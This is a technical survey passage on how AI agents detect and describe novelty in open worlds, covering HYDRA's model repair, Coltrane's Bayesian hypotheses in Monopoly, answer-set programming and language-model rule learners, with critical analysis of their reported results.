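In NovelCraft's category discovery task, the labelled pictures showed five known types of scene. One was the ordinary world, one had fences around the trees, and the other three each had a different added object (an anvil, sand or a block of coal). The unlabelled pool contained these five types and five new ones, each new type with a different added object. Feeney and colleagues gave the method the total number of classes, which was ten.

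| Method | All | Known classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| General pre-trained representation, k-means | 30.5% | 32.4% | 25.7% |
| Representation trained on NovelCraft, k-means | 72.3% | 83.9% | 41.9% |

The overall figure of 72.3% mostly reflects known classes, because they supplied 873 of the 1,205 pictures in the pool. Training on NovelCraft helped much more with known classes than with new ones. New classes gained 16 percentage points, but the training also used the unlabelled pictures, so the experiment doesn't show how much of this gain came from the known labels.

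The method put many pictures with a new object in the cluster for the ordinary world. This mistake is understandable because the object could occupy as little as 1% of the picture and everything else looked normal. The method also grouped rare known objects with a more common new one. Feeney and colleagues tried another method that allows clusters of different sizes, but it did slightly worse, at 71.5% overall. These scores date from 2022, so they are a baseline for this dataset and don't show what current methods can do.

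The five new objects had no effect on building the pogo stick, so even a perfect grouping would not have helped the agent with its task. The agent also would not have needed pictures to tell them apart, because the game lists every object in the world by name, and a new object appears as a name the agent hasn't seen before.

### How many new classes?

An agent in an open world isn't told how many new classes there are. One way to estimate the number is to cluster the labelled and unlabelled pictures together, trying different numbers of clusters, and keep the number whose clusters best match the known classes. This assumes that the new classes are about as broad as the known ones. If the known classes are breeds of dog, the agent may split an unfamiliar kind of animal into several narrow groups that people wouldn't distinguish.

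Finch doesn't need the number of clusters in advance, but it returns several groupings, from many small clusters to a few large ones. The agent still has to choose one. Jafarzadeh and colleagues used the grouping with the most clusters in their tests. Results from the grouping with the next most clusters were not statistically different.

Wallin and colleagues point out that methods for finding new classes in a mixed pool often assume that the number of new classes is known or that these classes are equally common. SemiHOC needs neither assumption because it places pictures in an existing tree, but it gives every new breed of cat the same label. An agent could combine the two approaches by sorting its unknowns into broad classes and then clustering within each. It would then be less likely to merge birds with flowers, and each new class would start with a place in the tree. But mistakes in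 the first step would carry over to the second, and ProHOC's results suggest that they would be common.

### Species, colour or danger

Jafarzadeh and colleagues' system formed one cluster of tree trunks and another of tree tops. ImageNet labels trees by species, so these clusters lowered the system's score. Yet they might be more useful than species labels to a robot driving through a forest, because it can collide with a trunk but pass under the top. Jafarzadeh and colleagues concluded that their score is not enough by itself and that people should check the clusters.

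Pictures alone don't determine the right way to group unfamiliar objects. Suppose a robot has 10 pictures of each of four unfamiliar snake species. Two are venomous, one green and one brown, and two are harmless, also one green and one brown. The robot could form four groups by species, two by colour or two by danger. Grouping by danger has a clustering accuracy of 50% when measured against species labels, because each group can match only one of its two species. Grouping by colour also scores 50%, although it puts venomous and harmless snakes together.

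The choice of representation and known classes usually determines which new groups a system will form, before clustering starts. If a system learns from labelled pictures to ignore colour, it is unlikely to group snakes by colour. The structure of a class tree can have a similar effect. In the ImageNet tree that Wallin and colleagues started from, a laptop is nine steps from a computer keyboard, because the tree follows the meanings of words. They rearranged it to reflect visual similarity, since a system can't place a new object correctly if the object doesn't look like the classes near it in the tree. But a group such as "slow-moving vehicles" depends on how things behave, so an agent may have to watch an object for a while to tell whether it belongs.

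Venomous and harmless snakes may look so alike that the robot can only learn the difference from experience or from someone who knows. Small groups leave it the most options, because it can later merge four species by danger or by colour, which it couldn't do if it had put all the snakes in a single group. But small groups take longer to form. With a minimum of 20 pictures per class, Jafarzadeh and colleagues' system would accept the 20 venomous snakes as one class if they passed the spread check, but it would leave four groups of 10 in the buffer.

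## Locating the faulty part of the agent's model

When gravity or the rules of a game change, every object may look the same as before, so grouping pictures won't help. An agent with a domain model can still notice the change because its predictions fail. It can then use model repair to look for an edit to the model that would have made the failed prediction correct. This edit is the agent's description of the novelty.

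The planning architecture HYDRA works this way. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of HYDRA in three domains built by outside groups: CartPole++, a version of CartPole in which the cart can move in four directions; Science Birds, a version of Angry Birds; and PogoStick, the pogo-stick task in Minecraft.

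### From failed prediction to repair

HYDRA's designers write its model in PDDL+, a version of PDDL that covers actions, events and processes, as T-SAL does. In Science Birds, launching a bird is an action, its flight is a process, and its collision with a block is an event. The agent makes assumptions about what it can't observe, such as that gravity is 9.8 and that a pig has 10 life points.

HYDRA's model is deterministic, although the test domains involve chance. For instance, when a tree yields a random number of logs, the model uses the maximum, and HYDRA makes a new plan if it gets fewer. Because a plan can fail by chance, a single failure is weak evidence of novelty.

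HYDRA has three monitors. One flags objects that match no known type. Another, used only in Science Birds, predicts the score for each shot with a neural network and flags large errors. The monitor that matters most for repair simulates the agent's plan in the model and compares the predicted states with the observed ones:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \gamma^i \,\lVert o_i - \hat{s}_i \rVert$$

Here $o_i$ is the observed state at step $i$, $\hat{s}_i$ is the predicted state and $n$ is the number of steps. The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later steps less weight, because rounding errors and sensor noise accumulate.

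Designers choose the distance measure and the threshold for each domain. In CartPole++, where the model is accurate, $C$ compares the positions of the cart and pole, and the threshold is 0.009. Science Birds is too complicated to model that closely, so its score is 50 for each pig whose survival the model predicted wrongly, plus the error in the bird's maximum height. The threshold there is 10.

Once the monitors indicate a novelty that calls for repair, HYDRA searches for a better model. Each permitted change adds a fixed step to one number in the model or subtracts it. In CartPole++, the step is 1 for the cart's mass, 0.1 for the pole's mass and 1 for the force of a push. The search works as follows:

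1. Start with the unrepaired model as the only candidate.
2. Take the most promising candidate and make new ones from it, each with one more change.
3. Simulate the original plan in each new candidate and compute $C$ against what the agent observed.
4. Rank the candidates by a weighted sum of $C$ and the number of changes, which favours simpler repairs.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a candidate's $C$ falls below the threshold.

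In one test, the cart became ten times heavier. HYDRA found a repair that added 9 to the cart's mass and changed nothing else, with $C$ at 0.0068. A person can read this description directly, unlike the changed weights of a neural network.

### The debt to automated diagnosis

Automated diagnosis means searching for the component that explains a faulty machine's behaviour. HYDRA applies this idea to the agent's own model, although Mohan and colleagues doubt that existing diagnosis methods would transfer easily.

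These agents also assume that there is only one fault. If a machine has ten components and each fails independently with a probability of 1%, the chance of exactly one failure is about 9%, while the chance of exactly two is about 0.4%. HYDRA's focused search therefore considers only repairs that repeat a single kind of change. It took an average of 1.34 seconds to find a repair for a heavier cart, compared with 19 seconds for the general search.

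The assumption is less likely to hold for novelties than for broken parts. If someone replaces the cart and pole with steel ones, a single cause changes two masses, and the focused search can't correct both in one repair.

Mohan and colleagues also describe a robot on a grid that turns slightly off course, so that both of its coordinates are wrong. A slippery floor, worn wheels or a weak motor could each cause both errors. If we assume there is only one fault, we can rule out separate explanations for the two coordinates, but we still can't tell which of these three causes is responsible.

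### What HYDRA repaired and missed

The table gives the results for CartPole++. Each episode lasts up to 200 steps.

| Novelty | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Cart 10 times heavier | Performance fell to about 40%, then recovered to about 100% in as few as 6 episodes |
| Push 2 times stronger | Performance fell by 80% to 90%, then recovered fully within a couple of episodes |
| Push 4 times stronger | Recovery within a few episodes, sometimes after a wrong first repair |
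| Pole 3 or 4 times longer | Performance fell, then largely recovered |
| Gravity raised to 20 | No significant drop and no attempt at repair |
| Gravity raised to 40 | Slightly worse performance, with one attempt at repair in 30% of trials |
| Gravity raised to 80 | The cart became uncontrollable, and repeated attempts at repair failed |

When the push doubled from 10 to 20, HYDRA estimated the new value as 20 or 21. With the heavier cart, a reinforcement-learning agent that kept training was still at about 40% after 300 episodes.

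The large drop after the change in push force contrasts with the result for Boult and colleagues' CartPole agent, which only had to rank its next pushes. HYDRA plans up to 200 steps ahead, and an error in the predicted speed probably grows with each step. Whether an agent needs an accurate description therefore depends on how it uses its model.

In two of the gravity tests, a description would have made no difference. With gravity at 20, HYDRA played well without one, and with gravity at 80, no sequence of pushes could keep the pole up.

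HYDRA was slower to repair its model in Science Birds. Gravity increased after episode 7, and birds fell short of their targets. HYDRA had recovered by episode 28 of 30, but the time it took to find the right repair varied widely between its five trials.

The monitors missed some novelties in Science Birds. The recognition system misclassified a new orange bird as a red one, so HYDRA didn't report it. The score monitor had an AUROC of 0.909 when gravity stopped affecting birds, but for a storm that blew them off course its AUROC was only 0.528, barely better than guessing.

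HYDRA can also adapt without describing the novelty. In one level, hitting the lower pig first made a platform collapse, and the falling blocks shielded the other pig. HYDRA had not worked out that the platform was the problem, but it moved the first task on its list to the end and so aimed at the other pig first. That shot was difficult, so HYDRA won about half the time.

In PogoStick, the novelty could help the agent, because breaking objects yielded two, three or five times the usual number of logs. HYDRA corrected the number in its model after one episode, and its average score rose from about 10,000 to about 15,000 because it needed fewer actions. An agent that looked for explanations only when it failed would have missed this improvement.

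### Rewriting actions instead of numbers

HYDRA's repair can change only numbers that its designers have selected. It can't add a condition to an action. Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, describe an agent for the pogo-stick task that can. Its model gives each action a set of preconditions, a set of effects and an executor, the low-level routine that carries it out. The agent responds to a failed prediction according to which part failed:

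- **A precondition does not hold.** The agent corrects its record of the current state and plans again. A thief may have taken the logs it meant to use.
- **Some effects differ from the prediction.** The agent rewrites the action's effects to match what it observed.
- **No effect occurs.** The agent can repeat the action in case the failure was a fluke, look for a missing precondition, or try related actions. If none of this works, it uses reinforcement learning to acquire a new executor.

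Suppose that trees no longer break unless the agent is holding a tool. The agent already knows that breaking other materials requires a tool, so it tries breaking a tree while holding one. If this works, it adds "holding a tool" to its model as a precondition for breaking trees. The agent can also add a new action to the model. For example, if an unfamiliar character gives it a free pogo stick, it can include that exchange in future plans.

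A new executor, a neural network trained to produce the effects the old action used to have, is less informative because it doesn't indicate why the old routine failed. It can still be useful. On four novelties chosen because the other strategies could not handle them, reinforcement learning raised success rates from 0–5% to 10–59%.

Two other components supply evidence about novelties. A behaviour model compares each character's actions with those of known types, so it can detect when a rival starts acting like a trader. It missed a version of this novelty in which the rival traded only when the agent approached it. A vision model flags unfamiliar images but doesn't identify what is unfamiliar in them, which makes the novelty hard to use in planning.

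The full evaluation covered 288 novelties, 72 of which were unknown to the developers. Each novelty had three runs of 50 episodes. A detection counted as correct if the agent reported the novelty after it appeared and raised no false alarm beforehand. Without the learned components, the agent did this in 83.3% of runs and completed 64.4% of tasks after the novelty. These are some of its results by category:

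| Category | Correct detection | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 95.9% | 82.9% |
| Actions of other characters | 61.1% | 94.4% |
| Relations | 96.3% | 48.4% |
| Interactions | 64.2% | 65.4% |
| Environment | 92.2% | 41.1% |

How easily the agent detected a change often did not match how well it then performed. Changes in what other characters do were hard to detect but probably seldom interfered with the task. Environmental changes, such as wind that moves the player, were easy to detect, yet the agent failed most of the tasks that followed. It may have described the change wrongly, or described it correctly but failed to find a way around it. The evaluation did not score the descriptions, so its results can't distinguish between these two explanations.

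Adding reinforcement learning raised the completion rate to 66.6%. The version with both reinforcement learning and the behaviour model had the best detection rate, 88.7%, but completed only 61.9% of tasks. Goel and colleagues evaluated each version only once because evaluation required a lot of computation, so differences this small are uncertain.

### Solving for a changed rule

*Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming, to find changed rules in Monopoly. A programmer writes facts and rules, and a solver finds every set of conclusions consistent with them.

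In the main example, a player with $500 pays a fine to leave jail. The agent's rules put the fine at $50, so it predicts that the player will have $450 left, but the player has $477. The agent replaces the fact "the fine is 50" with a rule that allows any whole number from 1 to 500. It then adds a constraint that rejects any value that would contradict the observed balance. Only 23 satisfies this constraint, so the agent records it as the new fine.

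Separate modules can search for different kinds of change in parallel. The agent can also recognise an action that isn't in its model, or one whose preconditions no longer determine whether a player can perform it.

Unlike HYDRA's search, this method checks every permitted value and requires an exact match. That suits Monopoly, where money comes in whole dollars. In CartPole, a tiny rounding error would rule out every value, including the correct one.

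The method also depends on how the programmer wrote the rules. In the program that Thai and colleagues print, the rule that deducts the fine hard-codes the amount as 50. Changing the separate fact about the fine would not affect the prediction, so the solver would reject every value. For the example to work, the rule must refer to that fact. Designers therefore have to decide in advance which parts of a rule can change.

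An outside team tested the agent on more than 60 novelties in at least 600 tournaments of 100 games. The agent detected all the action and interaction novelties without a false alarm. It missed only 20% of the relation novelties in the hard version. Some of these appear only after a move the agent might never make, such as building on the expensive green properties. An agent could choose actions to expose such changes.

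After the novelties appeared, the agent won between about 74% and 99% of games, depending on the category and difficulty. In the developers' own tests, it won 82% to 90% of games, while a version that did not handle novelties won 68% to 76%.

These results are weaker evidence for the logical method than they seem. The solver was so slow that the developers used Python code for the outside tests. Those tests also measured detection and winning, not whether the agent had identified the right rule. The agent was partly protected from wrong descriptions because it simulated only a few moves with the repaired rules before estimating the position's value by other means.

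### Different causes, identical motion

A repair can predict perfectly and still name the wrong cause. CartPole without friction gives an exact example. Let $F$ be the force of a push, $M$ the cart's mass, $m$ the pole's mass, $\ell$ half the pole's length and $g$ gravity. With $z$ for the cart's position and $\phi$ for the pole's angle, the standard equations of motion are

$$\ddot{\phi} = \frac{g\sin\phi - \cos\phi\,(a + r\ell\dot{\phi}^2\sin\phi)}{\ell\left(\tfrac{4}{3} - r\cos^2\phi\right)}, \qquad \ddot{z} = a + r\ell\,(\dot{\phi}^2\sin\phi - \ddot{\phi}\cos\phi),$$

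where

$$a = \frac{F}{M+m}, \qquad r = \frac{m}{M+m}.$$

The force and the masses affect the motion only through $a$ and $r$. Normally, $F = 10$, $M = 1$ and $m = 0.1$, so $a$ is about 9.09 and $r$ about 0.09. Halving the push reduces $a$ to 4.55 and leaves $r$ unchanged. Doubling both masses has the same effect. From the same starting position, the same sequence of pushes produces identical motion in both cases, so an agent cannot tell the two changes apart through ordinary play.

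HYDRA's step sizes would influence which explanation it chose. Halving the push takes five changes, while doubling both masses takes two. The focused search can't change both masses, but it can double the cart's mass alone in a single change. By the equations above, this predicts the cart's acceleration from rest to within about 1%, which might be close enough to end the search. If the real cause were a weak push, HYDRA could easily identify the cart's mass as the cause instead. Its preference for repairs with fewer changes would then reflect the designers' choice of step sizes more than evidence about the cause.

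The mistake is harmless for balancing the pole because both models lead to the same plans. It matters to a technician who has to decide whether to replace the motor or look for extra weight. It also matters if conditions change again. Suppose someone adds a load of 1 to the cart. Then $a$ is $5/2.1$, or about 2.4, with the weak push, but $10/3.2$, or about 3.1, with the doubled masses. An agent that chose the wrong model will now plan badly.

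The load or a collision with a ball of known mass would also reveal the cause. A fixed friction force would help too, because it slows a light cart more than a heavy one.

Sometimes the agent has the evidence it needs, but its inconsistency score discards it. In Science Birds, HYDRA can repair either gravity or the birds' launch speed. If $x$ is the horizontal distance, $v$ the launch speed and $\theta$ the launch angle, a bird's height is

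$$y = x\tan\theta - \frac{g x^2}{2v^2\cos^2\theta}.$$

Doubling gravity produces the same arc as dividing the launch speed by $\sqrt{2}$. The flight times differ, but HYDRA's score for this game uses only the bird's maximum height and which pigs survive. The two repairs therefore get the same score unless the difference in impact speed decides whether a pig dies. Adding flight time to the score would distinguish them without new observations.

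### Changes the model cannot express

If the true change isn't among the permitted edits, the search may return the closest permitted edit instead. For instance, the agent could mistake a storm that pushes birds downward for stronger gravity. Increasing gravity in its model might work for a few shots, then fail when the storm ends.

HYDRA's model, like T-SAL, cannot express sensor faults. Mohan and colleagues define the environment to include the function that produces observations, and they accept that a novelty can change that function, but the agent's model has no corresponding part. If a sensor starts to report the pole's angle as two degrees too large, HYDRA can only look for an explanation in masses, forces and other features of the world.

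An agent can sometimes detect that none of the changes it is considering explains what it observed. If no value of the jail fine fits the observations, the solver returns no solutions, which rules out a change to the fine alone. HYDRA gets a similar signal when its lowest inconsistency score stays above the threshold. That signal is less conclusive, because the search may not have reached the right combination of changes, or the threshold may be too strict for a noisy domain.

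Goel and colleagues say the agent's means of representation sets a hard limit on the novelties it can capture. Their agent can add preconditions and actions, but it can't extend the language it writes them in. Reinforcement learning may still find behaviour that works, in which case the agent can act but can't explain what changed.

Mohan and colleagues plan to let HYDRA add and remove preconditions, effects and whole processes, so that it could describe the storm as a new process instead of distorting gravity. But with more kinds of edits available, more repairs will fit the same observations. If HYDRA could add a wind of any strength, it could attribute a bird's falling short to wind, gravity or a weak launch. An agent could keep several repairs that fit and assign each a probability, instead of committing to the first.

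## Weighing rival hypotheses about a changed rule

Coltrane, which the research company Charles River Analytics built for SAIL-ON, keeps several explanations of a novelty and changes its confidence in each as new observations arrive. *An Integrated Architecture for Online Adaptation to Novelty in Open Worlds*, by Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, describes a 2022 version that played Monopoly and performed the pogo-stick task in Minecraft. Avi Pfeffer, the company's chief scientist, says on the project's web page, *COLTRANE*, that the design comes from the idea that knowledge is compositional and hierarchical.

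In the hierarchy for a die, the bottom layer holds the individual rolls. Above it is the distribution that generates them, which in ordinary Monopoly gives the faces 1 to 6 equal probability. The next layer is the type of die, which generates distributions over small positive whole numbers, with uniform ones more likely. The top layer can generate other types, such as a die with a face that sends the player to Boardwalk, though the 2022 version did not yet model such faces. Each layer is a probabilistic program (one that makes random choices), so Coltrane can calculate how likely an observation is under it.

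There are infinitely many possible dice, and Coltrane holds only a few of them as explicit hypotheses. It updates its confidence in these with Bayes' rule. For two hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ and observations $D$,

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid D)}{P(H_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(D \mid H_1)}{P(D \mid H_2)}.$$

This rule compares hypotheses that Coltrane already has. If all of them are wrong, the rule only moves confidence towards the least bad one. Coltrane therefore allows for the possibility that they are all wrong, and uses statistical tests to check whether the observations are too unlikely under every current hypothesis. If so, it declares a novelty and writes new hypotheses.

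### An impossible roll and a loaded die

A roll of 8 has zero probability on a die numbered 1 to 6, so it immediately rules out every hypothesis with a maximum of 6. A loaded die takes longer to identify because a fair die could also produce each of its rolls.

Suppose 1 and 2 each have probability 1/4 on the loaded die, and the other four faces have 1/8 each. On a fair die, every face has probability 1/6. A roll of 1 or 2 multiplies the odds in favour of the loaded die by 1.5, and any other roll multiplies them by 0.75. In logarithms, that is a gain of 0.405 or a loss of 0.288. The loaded die produces a 1 or 2 half the time, so the average gain per roll is

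$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 1.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 0.75 \approx 0.059 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of evidence measured in natural logarithms. Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 takes $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ nats, or about 51 rolls. Individual runs vary a lot. After 51 rolls of the loaded die, the evidence still favours the fair die about 13% of the time.

This calculation assumes the agent is already considering the right loaded die. But at the start it has only the fair die as a hypothesis, and has to notice that it fits badly. A standard way to do this is a chi-squared test, which compares how often each face came up with how often it would be expected to on a fair die. For this loaded die, the average result passes the 5% threshold after about 50 rolls and the 1% threshold after about 82. An agent that checks dozens of rules after every move would need a threshold of 1% or stricter to avoid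 constant false alarms. After rejecting the fair die, it still has to estimate the new probabilities.

### One doubled price

A changed price is easy to detect but hard to describe, because one price doesn't show how far the change extends. Suppose Boardwalk costs $800 instead of $400 in a game of Monopoly. The change could affect only Boardwalk, the dark blue properties, that side of the board or the whole board. It could affect only the purchase price, or every amount connected with a property, including rents, mortgages and the cost of houses.

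Coltrane pairs every group of properties that contains Boardwalk with every group of amounts that contains the purchase price, and writes a hypothesis for each pair. In this example, four groups of properties and two groups of amounts give eight hypotheses. Under each one, every amount in its group has doubled for every property in its group. A single amount within those groups that hasn't doubled is enough to refute the hypothesis, so broad hypotheses are easy to refute.

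| Observation | What it rules out | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|
| Boardwalk costs $800 | Nothing yet | 8 |
| Pacific Avenue, on the same side, costs its usual $300 | The whole side and the whole board | 4 |
| Park Place, also dark blue, costs $700 instead of $350 | Boardwalk alone | 2 |
| Boardwalk's rent is its usual $50 | All amounts | 1 |

The remaining hypothesis is that the purchase prices of the dark blue properties have doubled. If the prices of Boardwalk and Virginia Avenue had doubled but Park Place's had not, all eight hypotheses would have failed, and Coltrane would have had to write more. Coltrane records this process in a graph that links each refuted hypothesis to the ones that replaced it and includes the evidence that refuted it.

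The $800 price also fits a fixed increase of $400. Park Place would then cost $750 instead of the $700 expected from doubling, so the third observation would also distinguish between these two rules, but only if the agent had considered both.

Loyall and colleagues let Coltrane observe only events in the game, so it couldn't look up the remaining prices and had to wait for players to land on the right squares. It could keep playing in the meantime. Its planner simulates possible continuations of the game, and it can avoid the uncertain parts of the world or choose moves that work under several hypotheses. After the third observation in the table, for example, both remaining hypotheses give the same price for Boardwalk but different rents, so Coltrane can work out whether it can afford the property but not yet whether it is worth buying.

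The same method applies to colours. If Boardwalk turns lime green, Coltrane's hypotheses are that only Boardwalk has changed, that Boardwalk's whole group has changed, or that two groups have swapped colours.

Changes to the board's layout allow many more explanations. If a player throws a 7 and lands on the wrong square, someone may have added, removed or swapped squares anywhere along the way. Coltrane sometimes held thousands of such hypotheses before later moves narrowed them down.

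### How well it worked in Monopoly

Loyall and colleagues tested eleven novelties, chosen to cover what Coltrane could detect and reason about. The characterisation score below runs from 0 to 1 and drops when Coltrane reports the wrong type of novelty or misses the right one. The last two columns give wins in 100 games against three standard opponents, first with Coltrane's novelty detection off, then with it on.

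| Novelty | Characterisation score | Games needed | Wins, detection off | Wins, detection on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N0: Higher repair costs on cards | 0.00 | Never | 45 | 38 |
| N1: Boardwalk and Park Place swap positions | 1.00 | 2 | 45 | 40 |
| N2: Dice have different probabilities | 0.89 | 25 | 52 | 50 |
| N3: Higher tax | 1.00 | 4 | 40 | 41 |
| N4: Virginia Avenue's rent is 10 times higher | 1.00 | 2 | 45 | 48 |
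| N5: Railroads cost 4.5 times as much | 1.00 | 4 | 50 | 54 |
| N6: One die instead of two | 0.67 | 100 | 52 | 59 |
| N7: Three properties change colour | 1.00 | 3 | 39 | 45 |
| N8: Higher rents on Indiana Avenue | 1.00 | 2 | 34 | 45 |
| N9: Red properties cost a quarter as much, with 10 times the rent | 0.95 | 2 | 43 | 64 |
| N10: Boardwalk takes up 10 spaces | 1.00 | 4 | 39 | 61 |
| Total | | | 484 | 545 |

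Coltrane identified most changes to prices and layout within four games. The scores measure whether it identified the type of novelty, so a score of 1 for N4 doesn't prove that it had worked out exactly which rents had risen and by how much.

The agent never detected N0. Loyall and colleagues say cards and dice take longer because the agent has only partial information and the relevant events are rare. The repair cards are an extreme case. A player has to draw one, and the charge depends on how many houses and hotels they own, so a player with none pays nothing under either rule.

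The dice results are harder to explain. In the example above, 51 rolls are about 26 throws of a pair of dice, fewer than in a normal game, but Coltrane needed 25 games to detect N2. The dice in that test may have been closer to fair than those in the example. N6 should have been easy to detect, since only a single die can produce a total of 1. A pair also totals more than 6 in 58% of throws, so the chance of five throws in a row without such a total is only about 1%. Loyall and colleagues describe changes in the number of dice as quick to detect, yet the table gives 100 games for N6. They also state that these tests consisted of ten trials of ten games, which can't produce a figure of either 25 or 100.

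Coltrane won 545 of 1,100 games with detection on and 484 with it off. This difference is statistically significant ($p = 0.01$), but 43 of the 61 extra wins came from N9 and N10. On the other nine novelties, Coltrane won 420 of 900 games with detection on and 402 with it off, a gap that chance could easily produce. On N0, where Coltrane detected nothing, it won seven fewer games with detection on, which gives a sense of how much luck affected the results.

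The gains on N9 and N10 make sense because a player who understands either change has a large advantage. Red properties that cost a quarter of the old price and earn ten times the rent are worth buying at almost any stage. If players land on Boardwalk far more often, its owner collects far more rent.

Turning detection off also removes everything that depends on it, including the new hypotheses and the revised plans. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether holding several hypotheses works better than repairing a single model, as HYDRA does. Testing that would require a version of Coltrane that acts only on its best hypothesis. Researchers could also give another version the correct rule from the start, which would show how many wins Coltrane loses while it is still unsure of the rule.

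### Tests by outsiders

An independent team ran about 120 Monopoly trials of 20 games each, using novelties that Coltrane's developers had not seen. Coltrane reported a novelty in 66% of the games that contained one. When it detected a novelty, it usually did so within the first game. It won 50.0% of games before the novelties appeared and 51.8% afterwards, with a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. There was no version with detection turned off, so it isn't clear how much of this steady performance came from Coltrane's hypotheses and how much from novelties that did little harm.

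These trials, like the outside tests of Thai and colleagues' agent, measured whether the agent detected novelty and won, not whether it found the right rule. In the tournament format Kejriwal and Thomas describe, an agent reports a novelty with a yes-or-no signal.

Coltrane did much worse in Minecraft. In the independent tests, it detected 64% of novelties but built the pogo stick in only 34% of the games that contained one. In the developers' own tests, it detected all eight novelties perfectly but scored zero on two. One of these two changed the material of the arena's walls, which had no effect on the task. Loyall and colleagues suspect that the planner ran out of time because there were too many objects to form hypotheses about and plan around. An agent that ignored the walls could have built the pogo stick as usual, so the attempt to explain a harmless novelty probably caused the failure.

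The 2022 version also depended on its designers, who had built separate hierarchies for dice, cards, prices, colours and the layout of the board, and had decided which properties and amounts belonged together. In *Coltrane*, Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) present a more general version that searches for edits to an ordinary program describing how actions change the world. It needs no domain-specific preparation for novelty. They report that, in an external evaluation and their own demonstrations, it accurately described "interesting forms of novelty" and its performance recovered to its earlier level or higher. Designers no longer have to list the features that can change, though the original program still determines which edits are easy to reach.

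### Are changes usually small?

Coltrane starts from its current model and changes it in small steps, only as far as the observations require. By contrast, program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, often involves searching an entire programming language for the program that best combines prior plausibility with fit to the data. Loyall and colleagues justify the small steps by assuming that a novelty in a familiar domain is usually a small change to it. They don't test this assumption, for instance by comparing Coltrane with a version that has no preference for small edits.

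If the assumption of a single edit is right, the agent has far less searching to do. A model that allows 100 different single edits allows 4,950 pairs of edits and 161,700 sets of three. The agent can test all the single edits before it considers any pair. It can also keep using the rest of its model, which matters when it has to make its next move within seconds.

SAIL-ON's tests favoured this assumption because evaluators created novelties by modifying a working simulator. Even N9, which changed both prices and rents, consisted of two edits that an agent could observe separately. Changes in nature need not be so simple. Langley's underwater vehicle meets several changes at once, so an agent looking for one small edit that explains them all would not find one.

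An agent can also measure the size of a change in more than one way. Doubling Boardwalk's price affects one number, while doubling every price on the board affects 28. But in a program that computes every price with the same formula, doubling them all may take a single multiplication, while doubling only Boardwalk's requires an added condition. An agent that counts affected prices will prefer the narrow hypothesis, and one that counts program symbols will prefer the broad one. The agent can't tell which hypothesis is right until someone lands on another property. Coltrane avoids some of this problem by writing hypotheses of different breadths at the same time, but its initial confidence in each still influences its first moves.

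A strong preference for the old rules also delays learning. If an agent initially believes that a fair die is 100 times as likely as the loaded one in the example, it needs about 129 rolls instead of 51 to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the loaded die. That caution is sensible if dice rarely change, but after a change it leaves the agent relying on the wrong rule for longer.

A small change to a rule can require a large change in how to play. Loyall and colleagues imagine a game of Monopoly in which the players start with $200 instead of $1,500. Only one number differs, and the agent can describe the change immediately. But a strategy learned from ordinary games may be useless, because those games never start with so little money.

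### Language models that write and revise rules

Language models can write program edits that no designer listed beforehand. WorldCoder, which *Code World Model* (2026) surveys, has a language model write a Python program that models its environment and refine it through interaction. Another system in the survey is closer to Coltrane than WorldCoder is, because it uses a language model to guide the building of probabilistic programs for environments that the agent can only partly observe. *One Life to Learn* (2025) also infers explicit laws for environments that involve chance, using limited, unguided exploration.

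The agent in *Schema* (2026) revises a program while the language model stays fixed, so people can inspect and replay every revision. It can revise both how the program represents the state of the world and the rules for how that state changes. This could help with novelties that an agent's original model cannot express. *Schema* also describes PoE-World, which combines many small programs into one probabilistic model. A changed rule might then require replacing only a few of those programs.

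Small edits make sense only if the agent already has a model it trusts. The agent in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) starts with no rules, and its language model revises them after every episode. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) includes a rule learner that also starts with none. It first records a rule for the exact situation it has observed, then widens the rule to cover similar ones. In the Monopoly example, this learner would start with a rule for Boardwalk alone and extend it to other properties one at a time, whereas Coltrane considers the whole board from the start.

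*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) uses small program edits to explain mistakes rather than novelties. When a person or a language model gives a wrong answer to a grid puzzle, another language model edits lines of the correct program until it would produce the same wrong answer. The researchers also adapted a code-mutation program to generate every program one edit away from the original. An agent whose model has failed could check whether any single edit explains what it observed and, if none does, use a language model to suggest larger changes.

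Besides writing new hypotheses, an agent must give up old rules when the evidence contradicts them. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared 517 people with five language models from 2025 in 43 small grid worlds. In one of the three kinds of task, a rule changed partway through, and the player had to report when the change first became visible. People did better in every world and every kind of task. The comparison favoured them somewhat, because each human score was the 80th percentile of 20 attempts while each model had only one. Newer models may also have narrowed the gap. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes recognised that an observation contradicted a rule they had learned and then used the rule anyway. This happened mostly in a task where they had to fill in hidden parts of a picture.

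Software around the language model can prompt it to question the rule. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a language-model agent that follows a graph of possible stages of investigation. When certain conditions suggest a hidden change, the software adds a stage based on the hypothesis "The causal rule has changed" and notifies the language model, which then has to retest objects to find out whether the rule has switched permanently or alternates. An agent that looks for one edit to its model of the rule can easily miss this distinction, because when a rule alternates, the edited model can look correct at first and the old one later.

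*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) goes further by using a process outside the language model to decide which rules the model may use. Every hypothesis has the form "if condition $C$ holds and the agent does $A$, then $Y$ will happen". If a chemical decomposes unexpectedly, for example, the cause could be the temperature, the heating time or the container, and the agent may keep all three hypotheses until it can distinguish between them. A hypothesis becomes a rule only after enough different episodes, objects and independent tests support it, and some of these tests may be experiments the agent runs on purpose. The surprise that first suggested the hypothesis is never enough. Later counterexamples narrow, suspend or retire the rule.

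Wang and colleagues tested this in grid worlds where an agent must unlock a door and pick up a box. A blue key opens the door for the first 20 episodes and a green key for the next 20, but nobody tells the agent about the switch. The control system uses the same language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, without learned rules. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes.

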